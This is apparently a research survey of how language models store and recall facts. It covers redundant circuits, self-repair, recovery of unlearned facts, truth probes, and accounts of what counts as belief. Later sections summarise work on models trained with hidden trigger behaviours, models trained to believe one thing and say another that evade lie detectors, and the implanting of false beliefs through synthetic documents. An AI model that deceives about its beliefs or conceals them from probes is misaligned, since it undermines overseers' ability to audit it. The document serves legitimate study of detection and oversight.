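Both coordinates carry the same information, so losing one halves the signal instead of destroying it. Moving along (1, 1) changes the logits (singular value 2), but moving along (1, −1) has no effect (singular value 0) because the changes cancel. If the coordinates carried separate information, with Paris = x₁ and Rome = x₂, both singular values would be 1, and losing a coordinate would remove one city's logit entirely.

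Stolfo and colleagues expected dropout to encourage this kind of overlap. The singular values were indeed generally lower in the model with dropout, and the difference was greatest for about the ten smallest. This supports the idea that dropout changes how a model distributes information across coordinates.

However, the experiment compared only one matrix in a single pair of models. That matrix is used for all predictions, and the experiment didn't test any facts. Directions that appear unused can also have a purpose. The study is mainly about a group of neurons that make the model less confident by writing to such directions. Their output lengthens the final vector, so the normalisation step that follows scales down the whole vector, including the part that determines the logits.

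#### What a direct observation would require

In both matched comparisons, researchers inferred redundancy from other differences, without observing two separate copies of a fact in a model with dropout and only one in its counterpart. To look for copies, an experimenter could find a small set of components that is sufficient for the Paris fact in each model, remove that set, and search the remaining components for another. Finding a second sufficient set more often in models with dropout would be much stronger evidence, provided that the two sets didn't depend on the same earlier part.

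Dropout is also becoming less important in practice. Its main use is to prevent overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. Developers typically train large language models for only about one pass through a huge body of text, which makes overfitting less of a problem, so they usually don't use dropout. Dropout can't explain why a model trained without it has redundant ways to recall a fact.

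### Measuring how easily a fact can be suppressed

The AI researcher Quintin Pope proposed a more general way to investigate how training choices affect stored facts. In the BERT experiment, suppressing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer. Pope suggested averaging this reduction over many facts and using the average as a score for how well current interpretability methods work on a model. Researchers could then retrain the model with different architectures, settings and forms of regularisation (methods such as dropout that limit overfitting), and compare the scores.

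Comparing the score between models that differ only in dropout would test whether dropout causes redundancy more directly than editing does. If suppressing the chosen neurons lowered the probability of right answers by an average of 29% in a BERT model trained with dropout and 50% in one trained without it, dropout would seem to make facts less dependent on a few neurons. But a low score could also occur because the search chose the wrong neurons, or because the model is so confident that a large fall in a logit hardly changes the probability.

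The score also wouldn't distinguish copying from spreading, since both protect a fact from the loss of a few neurons. Removing more and more neurons could help distinguish them. Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 10 in logits. If the model spreads the fact evenly over 100 neurons, each removal lowers the lead by 0.1. If it has two full copies and uses the second only when the first fails, the lead stays near 10 until the experimenter has damaged both, then collapses.

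Pope also suggested training models to get high scores. The search for knowledge neurons uses gradients, so training could reward a network for concentrating a fact's influence in the neurons the search selects. He acknowledged that a network might learn to score well without becoming easier to understand, and recommended using independent measures to check for this. He thought models could become more interpretable with little loss of performance, citing research that had reproduced the benefits of dropout by adding a term to the loss and noise to the weight updates.

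One commenter on Pope's proposal argued that brains are a poor guide to artificial networks because brains need a lot of redundancy to survive injuries. The commenter thought this redundancy is why stimulating a region with an electrode can work at all. Pope answered that dropout and similar noise disturb artificial networks far more often than injuries disturb brains. If the commenter is right about redundancy, storing a fact redundantly would make it easier to activate and harder to suppress.

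## Several routes to the same fact

The experiments on the Hydra effect ablated layers only at the last token, so they do not show whether the earlier enrichment of the subject's vector is also redundant. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) investigated that step in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. For each fact, they searched for a minimal path, a set of layers that is enough to produce the answer but stops being enough if any layer is removed.

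### Lock and isolate

Their example is the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". An operation called lock finds where the path can end. It copies the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer into every later layer, so those layers can't process the name further. The model processes the other tokens as usual. The path ends at the earliest layer where the model still answers "German" after locking, which is layer 9 in their illustration.

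The isolate operation tests whether the model can produce its answer without certain earlier layers. It uses a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English". To test a path made up of layers 4 and 8, the experimenters feed Merkel's original token vectors directly into layer 4, and layer 4's output directly into layer 8. In the skipped layers they insert the activations for Bill Gates. The token "is" can attend to the name in any layer, so any information it gets from a skipped layer now favours "English". If the model still outputs "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to produce that answer.

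The search always tries the longest jump first. In the example, jumping from the token vectors to layer 5 produces "English", but jumping to layer 4 produces "German", so layer 4 joins the path. From there the longest jump that works is to layer 8. The search continues until locking the latest vectors gives the right answer. To look for an alternative path, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search but let it continue past the layer where the first path had to end.

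They applied this to 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models.

| | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer at which the answer is available | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average length of the first path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Prompts with a different working path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
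| Prompts with a working hybrid path | 35.4% | 32.8% |

The path lengths count the token vectors as a step, and the layers are numbered from 0, so a path through every layer up to layer 4 has length six. By that count, Llama's first paths skip only 0.7 layers on average, and two thirds skip none. The evidence that recall skips layers therefore comes mainly from Qwen, where 78.6% of first paths skip at least one layer, and from the alternative paths.

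A hybrid path joins the beginning of the first path to the end of the alternative path. Hybrid paths work for about a third of prompts, which suggests that a deeper layer can sometimes take over a half-finished computation.

The search is greedy, committing to each jump without checking whether a shorter one would have led to a better path. It can miss many working paths, so Hochman and colleagues regard their figures as a lower limit on redundancy. But an alternative path counts as different if it differs from the first in any layer, so the 80.1% can include facts whose paths partly overlap. The depth of the alternatives also depends on the method. When the experimenters filled the skipped layers with Merkel's latest vectors instead of Gates's activations, Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average, although their length hardly changed.

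The most important caveat is that the alternative paths may play no part in normal runs. Hochman and colleagues say these paths could be leftovers from training that the model uses only during an intervention.

### How models repair themselves

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated attention heads one at a time in several model families, using ordinary text, to see how the rest of the model responded. Many heads in the later layers had some of their contribution restored, partly by a source the researchers hadn't expected. The repair was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and more than the head's lost contribution on another.

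Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head that promotes the answer usually shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′, and everything that remains grows. If the answer's logit is z and the head contributed d to it, the change in the logit is approximately

Δz = (S/S′ − 1)z − (S/S′)d.

Suppose the logit of "Paris" is 12, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27, so rescaling offsets nearly half the loss without any other component responding. Rescaling also raises the logit of a rival such as "Rome" from 9 to 9.18, so the lead of "Paris" falls from 3 to 2.55, a drop of almost the full 0.5. An experimenter who measures this lead is much less likely to mistake rescaling for a second source of the fact. Rushing and Nanda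 estimate, very roughly, that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect.

Late MLP layers also contributed to the repair by suppressing less, as the Hydra experiments had already shown. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this effect. In the last MLP layer of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that contributed most to the repair offset at least 10% of one head's effect in over 40% of the cases tested. The neurons involved differ between prompts, so there is no fixed set to find and switch off.

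*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attention head in GPT-2 small that suppresses words already in the prompt. When earlier layers predict another "love" after "All's fair in love and", head 7 in layer 10 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

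In the sentences about Mary and John, this head and a similar one suppress the right name. Ablating the name movers leaves the two heads less to suppress, and this drop in suppression explains 39% of the self-repair. Backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so they attend to it more when the name movers fail. *Copy Suppression* (2023) also reports weaker copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout. Copy suppression probably contributes little to recall of the Paris fact, because "Paris" doesn't usually appear earlier in the prompt.

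Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components act when earlier ones have left work undone. To test this, they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backup heads began copying the name. In a normal run, earlier heads have already copied the name before the backup heads can act. The idea doesn't fit every component, since heads that continue repeated sequences don't seem to have replacements.

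Hochman and colleagues' jumps resemble this test because they also feed a deep layer a vector that earlier layers would normally have processed further. An alternative path may therefore show what deep layers can do with a partly processed vector, rather than what they do with the vector they normally receive.

### Four meanings of redundancy

The word "redundancy" covers at least four arrangements, which have different consequences for the Paris fact.

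| Arrangement | What the model has | Effect of removing one part |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in weights | Two sets of weights that each link France to Paris | The other set can still supply "Paris" |
| Spare routes | Two sequences of components that can each produce "Paris", perhaps from one stored link | The answer survives unless both routes need that part |
| Compensation after damage | Later components that change their output when an earlier one fails | The loss is smaller than the part's normal contribution |
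| Partial contributions | Several components that each add something to the logit of "Paris" | The logit falls by that part's share, and "Paris" may still win |

The requirement that the model hold a fact once would clearly be broken only if its weights contained multiple copies of the fact. The path experiments show, at most, that the model has spare routes to a fact. Both paths for Merkel could rely on the same early layer to link her to Germany, or a deep layer could contain a second link. A search over whole layers can't distinguish these cases.

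Finding routes that share few parts doesn't settle the question either. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that could still complete the sentences about Mary and John when every other connection was set to zero. A penalty steered each new search away from connections already found. Two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared 96, and each produced the right name every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that both sets are active in normal runs, unlike backup heads.

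Their own control casts doubt on this. When they removed the first set from the full model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, no better than guessing between two names, even though more than 90% of the second set remained. A set of connections that works alone evidently can't always take over inside the full model.

A route may also give the right answer alone by a method that the intact model may not use. Chen and colleagues found a chain of just three connections that gave the right name 86.7% of the time, and it runs through head 7 in layer 10, the copy-suppressing head. With no information about where to attend, this head probably attends to all words about equally. It would then suppress "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary", which gives the right answer.

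Circuits that look different can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence, using common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with one group of tokens generally also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The circuits may differ because the search chooses arbitrarily among connections that matter about equally.

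### What ablation misses

Copies, spare routes and compensation all make ablation understate what a component does in normal recall. Partial contributions are less of a problem if the experimenter measures the change in the logits and not just whether the answer changes.

Comparing the total loss with the component's direct effect reveals some of the hidden contribution. Rushing and Nanda also recommend holding the normalisation fixed, or at least not replacing outputs with zeros, since zeros change the vector's length most. They consider self-repair a smaller problem for experiments that only test whether a component matters, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest.

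Sometimes cutting connections has a large effect only when more than one is cut. When Chen and colleagues cut any one of the three connections above in the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two lowered it to about 31%. No one could have predicted this drop by testing the connections one at a time. It's unclear why the second cut matters so much, since the three form a single chain that one cut already breaks.

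### Facts that return after unlearning

Erasing a fact is harder than showing that a component matters, because the model can still recall the fact if one route survives. Unlearning methods usually train a model further so that it stops giving certain answers but keeps its other abilities. *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such methods on Llama-3.1-8B. After unlearning Stephen King, for example, a model might fail to name the author of *The Shining* but succeed when asked who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. Averaged over the methods, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 20.1% on direct questions, from 97.2% to 27.0% on two-step questions and from 84.1% to 33.9% on three-step questions.

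Shah and colleagues decoded the activations to find which layers the names emerged in. For a direct question, the author's name usually emerged in the middle layers. For a two-step question, the book's name emerged in layers 1 to 11 and the author's in layers 12 to 32. Shah and colleagues suggest that unlearning disrupts the usual route and leaves the later one intact. This fits the deeper paths in Hochman and colleagues' experiments. However, the decoded activations came from the model before unlearning, so they don't show which layers supplied the answers that survived.

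Indirect questions don't always recover more than direct ones. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six unlearning methods on three models, using several kinds of indirect question. After gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text, Llama's accuracy fell by 72.0% on direct questions, by 82.8% on questions that chain two facts, and by only 33.3% on questions it could answer by elimination. Unlearning can also damage a model's ability to combine facts, which would make a surviving fact look erased on chained questions.

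#### Return without a second route

The return of an unlearned fact doesn't prove that the model had another route to it. Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits, can also bring unlearned facts back. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Rounding both to the nearest tenth gives 0.5, so the change disappears. In Qian and colleagues' tests, quantisation restored 85.7% of the direct answers that Llama had stopped giving after unlearning by gradient ascent. The facts returned because rounding had largely undone the damage to the original route.

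Some methods of removing knowledge from a model resist its recovery. *KUDA* (2026) describes one that alters the model's internal representations of the target knowledge, and quantisation to 8 or 4 bits did not consistently restore that knowledge. In Qian and colleagues' tests, a method called PALU also resisted recovery well on Llama but halved the model's score on a reasoning benchmark.

Changing only the prompt can also recover unlearned facts. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasising the question's key words restored about twice as much as sampling varied answers did. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so they must still have contained enough to produce the answer.

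Further training on harmless text can also bring erased facts back. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), text that resembled the erased text in sentence structure restored more than text on the same topic. After erasure by 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on structurally similar text were enough to restore facts, while text on the same topic restored nothing. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that networks trained on logical formulas recovered erased items even when the new training data was unrelated. It offers two explanations, neither of which requires a second copy of the erased item. The original erasure may have been so shallow that small disturbances undo it, or training on other items may rebuild features that they share with the erased one.

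More connections to other facts don't always protect a fact from unlearning. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how strongly facts were linked to other facts. Before unlearning, well-connected facts were easier to recall (correlations of about 0.39 to 0.51). This advantage shrank but remained after one unlearning method. After another, based on gradient ascent, the correlation became negative (−0.14 to −0.25), probably because well-connected facts share weights, so unlearning many of them together damages the same weights repeatedly.

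If several routes depend on one stored link, removing that link should work better than blocking the routes one by one. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) supports this. Erasure was more robust when edits targeted the components that look up a fact and enrich the subject, instead of those that later extract the answer. Causal tracing had selected proportionally more of the extraction components, which may be one reason erasures guided by it fail. If a model instead stores separate copies of the link, engineers would have to find and remove every one.

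### Reading a fact that has several routes

An auditor only has to read a fact, which is easier than erasing it. If two routes both write "German" into Merkel's vector, an auditor who reads the vector after both routes have reached it gets the right answer whichever route supplied it. Redundancy may even help, because the reading still works if one route fails.

Unlearned models provide some evidence for this. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder on each layer's activations and recovered answers that the models no longer gave, across several unlearning methods. It concludes that these methods mostly make the output insensitive to information that is still present. But like any trained probe, the decoder might supply some of the answers itself, so its accuracy needs a baseline, as *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) points out for linear probes. A good baseline would be the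 same decoder applied to a model that had never seen the facts.

A single reading can also miss part of what the model uses. When Hochman and colleagues supplied only the final vector of a first path and put Gates's activations in all earlier layers, Llama still gave the right answer in 55.5% of cases and Qwen in about 44%. In the other cases, later tokens also depended on information from the name at earlier layers.

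Conflicting copies would be a greater problem. If an edit changed the capital of France to "Lyon" in one copy and left it as "Paris" in another, an auditor who read only one copy could confidently report either city, and the model's answer might depend on which copy it used for a given question.

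## When a stored association counts as a belief

A stored link between France, capital and Paris is not enough for a belief, because a link between three things is neither true nor false. An auditor who checked every place where a model stores the capital of France, and found "Paris" each time, would know only that the model has this link. The same link helps the model process the statement "Paris is the capital of France", its negation, and the question of whether Paris is the capital. Someone who believes the fact accepts the statement, rejects the negation and answers yes to the question.

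### Denials, stories and misconceptions

A model might complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" but say no when a user asks whether Paris is the capital of France. Its outputs would then give conflicting evidence about whether it believes the fact. The model may be lying, or it may use different components for the two tasks. Elhelo and colleagues found masks that would allow the second explanation.

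A user might ask a model for a story in which Lyon is the capital of France. As the model writes, something in its activations must connect the French government with Lyon, and that connection guides what it writes. But the model need not believe that Lyon is the capital, just as a novelist can write such a story without believing it. If the user interrupts to ask what the capital really is, a good model says Paris.

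Many people wrongly think that Sydney, rather than Canberra, is the capital of Australia. A model that predicts what these people write has to link Australia, capital and Sydney. This link is stored in the weights, and it may be as easy to find as the link to Canberra. Finding an association in the weights therefore doesn't show whether the model believes it or has only learned that other people do.

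### Concepts and attitudes

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, provides terms for what is missing. France and capital are concepts. A proposition combines concepts into something that can be true or false. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" expresses a proposition. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it for the sake of argument. In the story about Lyon, the model supposes that Lyon is the capital. In the Australian case, it may believe a different proposition, that many people take Sydney to be the capital.

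Chalmers argues that interpretability has to identify a system's attitudes, such as beliefs and goals, because we can't predict what a system will do from its concepts alone. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system could be representing either an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even knowing the complete proposition isn't enough, since a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is a war.

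He also matches dispositional beliefs, which a person keeps while asleep, to a network's weights, and occurrent beliefs, which are active judgments, to its activations. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a system that lists an AI's attitudes as they change. During a chess game, the log might record that the AI has the goal of winning and judges with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win.

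A complete log of beliefs is probably impossible. Anyone who believes that Paris is the capital of France arguably also believes that either Paris is the capital of France or the Moon is made of cheese, and so on for endlessly many alternatives. This is a problem for simple correspondence too, because a finite network can't have a separate item for each of infinitely many beliefs. At best, it could have one for each of the beliefs from which the others follow.

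Philosophers mostly appeal to information or use to decide what an internal state represents. A state represents cats on the first approach if it reliably occurs when cats are present, and on the second if it makes the system behave in ways directed at cats. Probes test for information, while causal tracing tests almost entirely for use. Chalmers finds the case for representation stronger when the two agree, as in an experiment on a network that plays the board game Othello. Researchers trained a probe to read which colour of piece was on a square, then changed the activations so that the reading switched from black to white. The network's next moves suited a white piece on that square.

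Chalmers argues that interpretability can work with a broader category of "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind. A thermostat, for example, represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims at 70, whether or not it has a mind. This answers the objection that only things with minds have beliefs, and that it is controversial whether any AI has a mind. The reply works, but it sets a low bar for having an attitude. The difficulty is then telling one attitude from another, which the available methods do poorly. For example, restoring a vector can bring back the answer "Paris" whether the model is asserting a fact or continuing a story.

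### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a more testable account. They ask whether a model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses the marks to decide what to write. This changes what an experimenter looks for. Knowledge neurons and edited layers were candidates for holding one fact each, whereas a truth mark would be a single pattern that applies to every fact. The representation has to meet four conditions, each to some degree:

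1. Accuracy: readings of the mark are mostly right for statements on which the model should have true beliefs, such as those about well-known capitals.
2. Coherence: if the model marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true, it marks the negation as false. Rewording a sentence doesn't change its mark, and the marks also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
3. Uniformity: the same way of reading the mark works for cities, numbers and plants.
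4. Use: the model relies on the mark in the way one relies on a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to explain why models perform so well. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one has to assume the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, since someone could train a model on nothing but falsehoods, but decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test.

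Neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough for a pattern to count as a belief. Researchers need test statements whose truth is beyond dispute, and most people accept those statements. A pattern that tracks "most people would agree" therefore looks accurate until someone tests it on a common misconception, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A pattern that tracks "true in this story" can be coherent when the story makes Lyon the capital of France, because it marks "Lyon is the capital" as true and its negation as false.

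An experimenter can test whether a model uses its marking of a statement as true or false by changing that mark. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false makes it recommend a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation. Lying makes the test harder to interpret, because a liar needs true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does. The model that denies the Paris fact would count as lying if it marked the fact as true and used that mark to choose a false answer.

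Uniformity is the easiest condition to dispute. A model could represent truth one way for geography and another way for arithmetic, and it seems odd to say that it would then believe nothing. Herrmann and Levinstein largely accept this, saying that such a model would have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. They defend uniformity as a practical condition, since without it nobody could use a probe trained on known facts to find out what a model believes about unknown ones.

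### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes theories that identify beliefs with internal representations from dispositional theories, which define beliefs by their correspondence to behaviour. On a dispositional account, a model believes that Paris is the capital of France if it tends to say so, to address letters for the French government to Paris, and to object when someone says the capital is Lyon. This account doesn't require the fact to be stored in one place, so a model could hold two copies of it or spread it over a thousand neurons and still have one belief.

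The best argument for this view is that people have always attributed beliefs this way, and have done so successfully for thousands of years without seeing inside one another's heads. Decision theory likewise derives a person's beliefs and desires from their preferences. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents, programs in which a language model plans and acts, have beliefs according to every viable version of the dispositional theories it considers. It reaches the same conclusion about interpretationism, the view that having a belief depends on being suitably interpretable as having it.

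Some versions also seem to imply that thermometers have beliefs. Defenders can add background conditions that a thermometer doesn't meet, but they then have to specify and justify them.

Herrmann and Levinstein raise a more practical difficulty. An economist can find out what a person thinks by offering a choice between a dollar if one claim is true and a dollar if another is. A model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. Its answers also depend on everything in the prompt, and no prompt can guarantee that it has stopped playing a role, though its internals are completely open to inspection. Herrmann and Levinstein also argue that models show little behaviour beyond producing text. That argument is weaker now that models have begun to carry out long tasks with tools, but the dependence on context remains. A dispositional account can say that the model that completes "Paris" but denies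 the fact half-believes it, which may be correct but doesn't tell an auditor what the model will do next.

### The sceptics

Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. Tracking the truth could similarly help a model predict text.

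The reply shows only that models could have beliefs, and its proponents consider it an empirical question whether they do. Sceptics can also draw a better argument than Shanahan's from the Sydney case. Training rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their mistakes, so it could do well by recording who tends to say what, without marking anything as true. But a great deal of text comes from people who are trying to get things right, and a single record of the facts is an efficient way to predict all of it.

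*Difficulties with evaluating a deception detector* argues that claims about a current model's beliefs and goals are difficult to establish at best, and that at worst the facts may not settle them. It gives the example of a model trained to misbehave only after a certain trigger phrase. The model could be deceiving its developers, or the phrase could set off something like a reflex. One way to distinguish between these is to test the supposed belief on tasks very different from those in training, where a reflex should fail.

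### Truth probes

If a model's activations encode whether a sentence is true or false, a probe might detect this. The simplest method is the difference of means, which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used in 2023 under the name mass-mean probing. It averages the activations for true statements, subtracts the average for false ones, and takes the result as the direction of truth. To test whether a model used this direction, Marks and Tegmark gave it a statement to judge, shifted its activations along the direction, and checked whether the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed.

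#### Contrast-consistent search

The difference of means needs labelled statements, so people must already know what is true. Collin Burns and colleagues avoided this in 2022 with contrast-consistent search, which uses only the logic of negation. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* describes the method. The experimenter writes pairs such as "Paris is the capital of France" (x⁺) and "Paris is not the capital of France" (x⁻), and saves the model's activations for each. A probe p turns the activations for a sentence into a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

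(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is small when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives 0.9 to a statement and 0.2 to its negation, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

A probe that gives 0.2 to the Paris statement and 0.9 to its negation also has a loss of 0.05. The method therefore doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", and accuracy can't fall below 50%, since one can always swap the ends. The probe's outputs also don't measure the model's confidence. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001, so training pushes the outputs toward 0 and 1 however unsure the model is.

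Burns and colleagues reported accuracy that was often above 80% and, on average, slightly higher than that of the models' own answers. But it was only 62.1% for GPT-J, the one strictly left-to-right model in their study.

#### Negation and change of topic

A year before proposing their four conditions, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both kinds of probe on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They first rebuilt a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that trains a small neural network on labelled statements. They trained the network on all topics but one, then tested it on the remaining topic. Changing the topic reduced accuracy moderately. Accuracy ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 97% for capitals, although the statements about capitals overlapped heavily with the training statements about cities.

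Negation lowered the probes' accuracy far more. Levinstein and Herrmann turned statements like "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows accuracy on scientific facts. For the last column, they also trained the probes on the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies.

| Layer | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after the extra training |
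|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

A probe that could not process negation might have scored about 50%. Scores below 40% suggest that it was detecting something that goes with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. One candidate is whether the words in a sentence belong together. "Paris" and "France" do, so the probe would label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. It would label "Paris is not in Australia" as false, although that sentence is true. Such a probe would be detecting the stored association rather than a belief.

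Contrast-consistent search failed differently. The linear probes reached a very low loss of 0.002 to 0.004, so they had found a property that was consistent across negation. But their accuracy was only 53% to 56%, close to the minimum of 50%, which means the property wasn't truth.

#### Truth probes since 2025

Later work partly overturned the result on negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B and suggested that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained linear probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one.

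In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained to tell true from false sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4. But in layers 4 to 10 its score on negated sentences was close to 0, so it got nearly all of them backwards. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked for both. In the early layers, the main direction that separated true from false statements flipped with negation, and in later layers a direction that did not depend on negation replaced it.

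This doesn't fully explain the failures in LLaMA 30b, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed only the last layers. Either the model never developed a general direction, or it had one in the middle layers. A commenter on *Still no lie detector for LLMs* recommended trying every layer, and reported that the best probe for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was at layer 22 of 80.

Coherence has therefore improved, but uniformity is still weak. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a sentence, the truth direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the direction found without it. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, barely above chance, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82.

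Part of the trouble may be that most probes can only classify a statement as true or false. A model may have no view on whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, and a probe with two classes can't show that. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise the assumptions behind existing probes and propose one with more than two classes.

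The hardest test is a model that believes one thing and says another. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) trained 13 such models and checked their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning and on new tasks. Detectors that worked on models told to lie, including two kinds of activation probe, did much worse on these models. Only a judge that read the models' reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the check had favoured beliefs that show up in reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Asking the model directly can work about as well as any other method. When researchers at Anthropic had models classify their own statements as truthful or not, the average AUROC was 0.82, and the researchers' best method raised it only to 0.88.

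### How deeply models believe implanted facts

Another way to study belief is to create one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were egregious, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were subtle technical errors, or invented news from before or after the end of the model's training data. They compared three methods:

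- Prompting: Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- Editing: they used AlphaEdit, a recent relative of ROME, after breaking each fact's background story into single-sentence claims.
- Synthetic documents: they trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other texts that took the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

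Researchers measured how deeply a model believed a fact by testing whether the belief was general and robust, and whether its internal representation resembled those of true facts. These tests draw on both dispositional and representational accounts of belief.

#### Generality and robustness

One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. In the tests of generality, the model wrote software for a smart oven, described safety rules for a bakery, and estimated a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. Prompting and synthetic documents both worked well on such tasks, except when the facts were egregiously false. Editing worked poorly, often implanting one consequence of a fact and missing the rest. Converting a long story into short claims may have hurt editing's results, but making more edits per claim didn't help.

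The other two methods, prompting and training on documents, differed in robustness. Slocum and colleagues told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer with what it actually believed. They also asked it to find errors in texts that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact under these challenges, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning also made little difference, with at most 10% of Qwen3-32B's reasoning traces changing position.

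The exceptions resemble the model that completes "Paris" and then denies it. A model trained on documents about the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Plausibility mattered throughout, and the probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted success well, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures.

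#### Pretending and believing

The researchers also tested pretence, as in the story about Lyon, by instructing a model to pretend that a false claim was true. The model did well on direct questions but poorly when told to examine its own reasoning. This is some evidence that behaviour alone can distinguish supposition from belief.

A warning at the top of each training document that its contents were false hardly weakened the implanted beliefs, except when the facts were egregiously false. But when training conversations began with an instruction to pretend that the facts were true, the model no longer believed them once the instruction was removed. Slocum and colleagues suspect that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. If so, whether a model believes a false statement or only role-plays believing it can depend on how training presents the statement.

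#### Resemblance to true facts

The internal test used ordinary truth probes, trained on general knowledge, to classify the implanted facts. Whether a false fact had been implanted by prompting or by training on documents, the probes usually classified it as true and the real fact as false. Prompted models often dropped the false fact under pressure, so a model can evidently pass this test without firmly believing the fact. The probes may have been detecting what the model treats as true in the current conversation.

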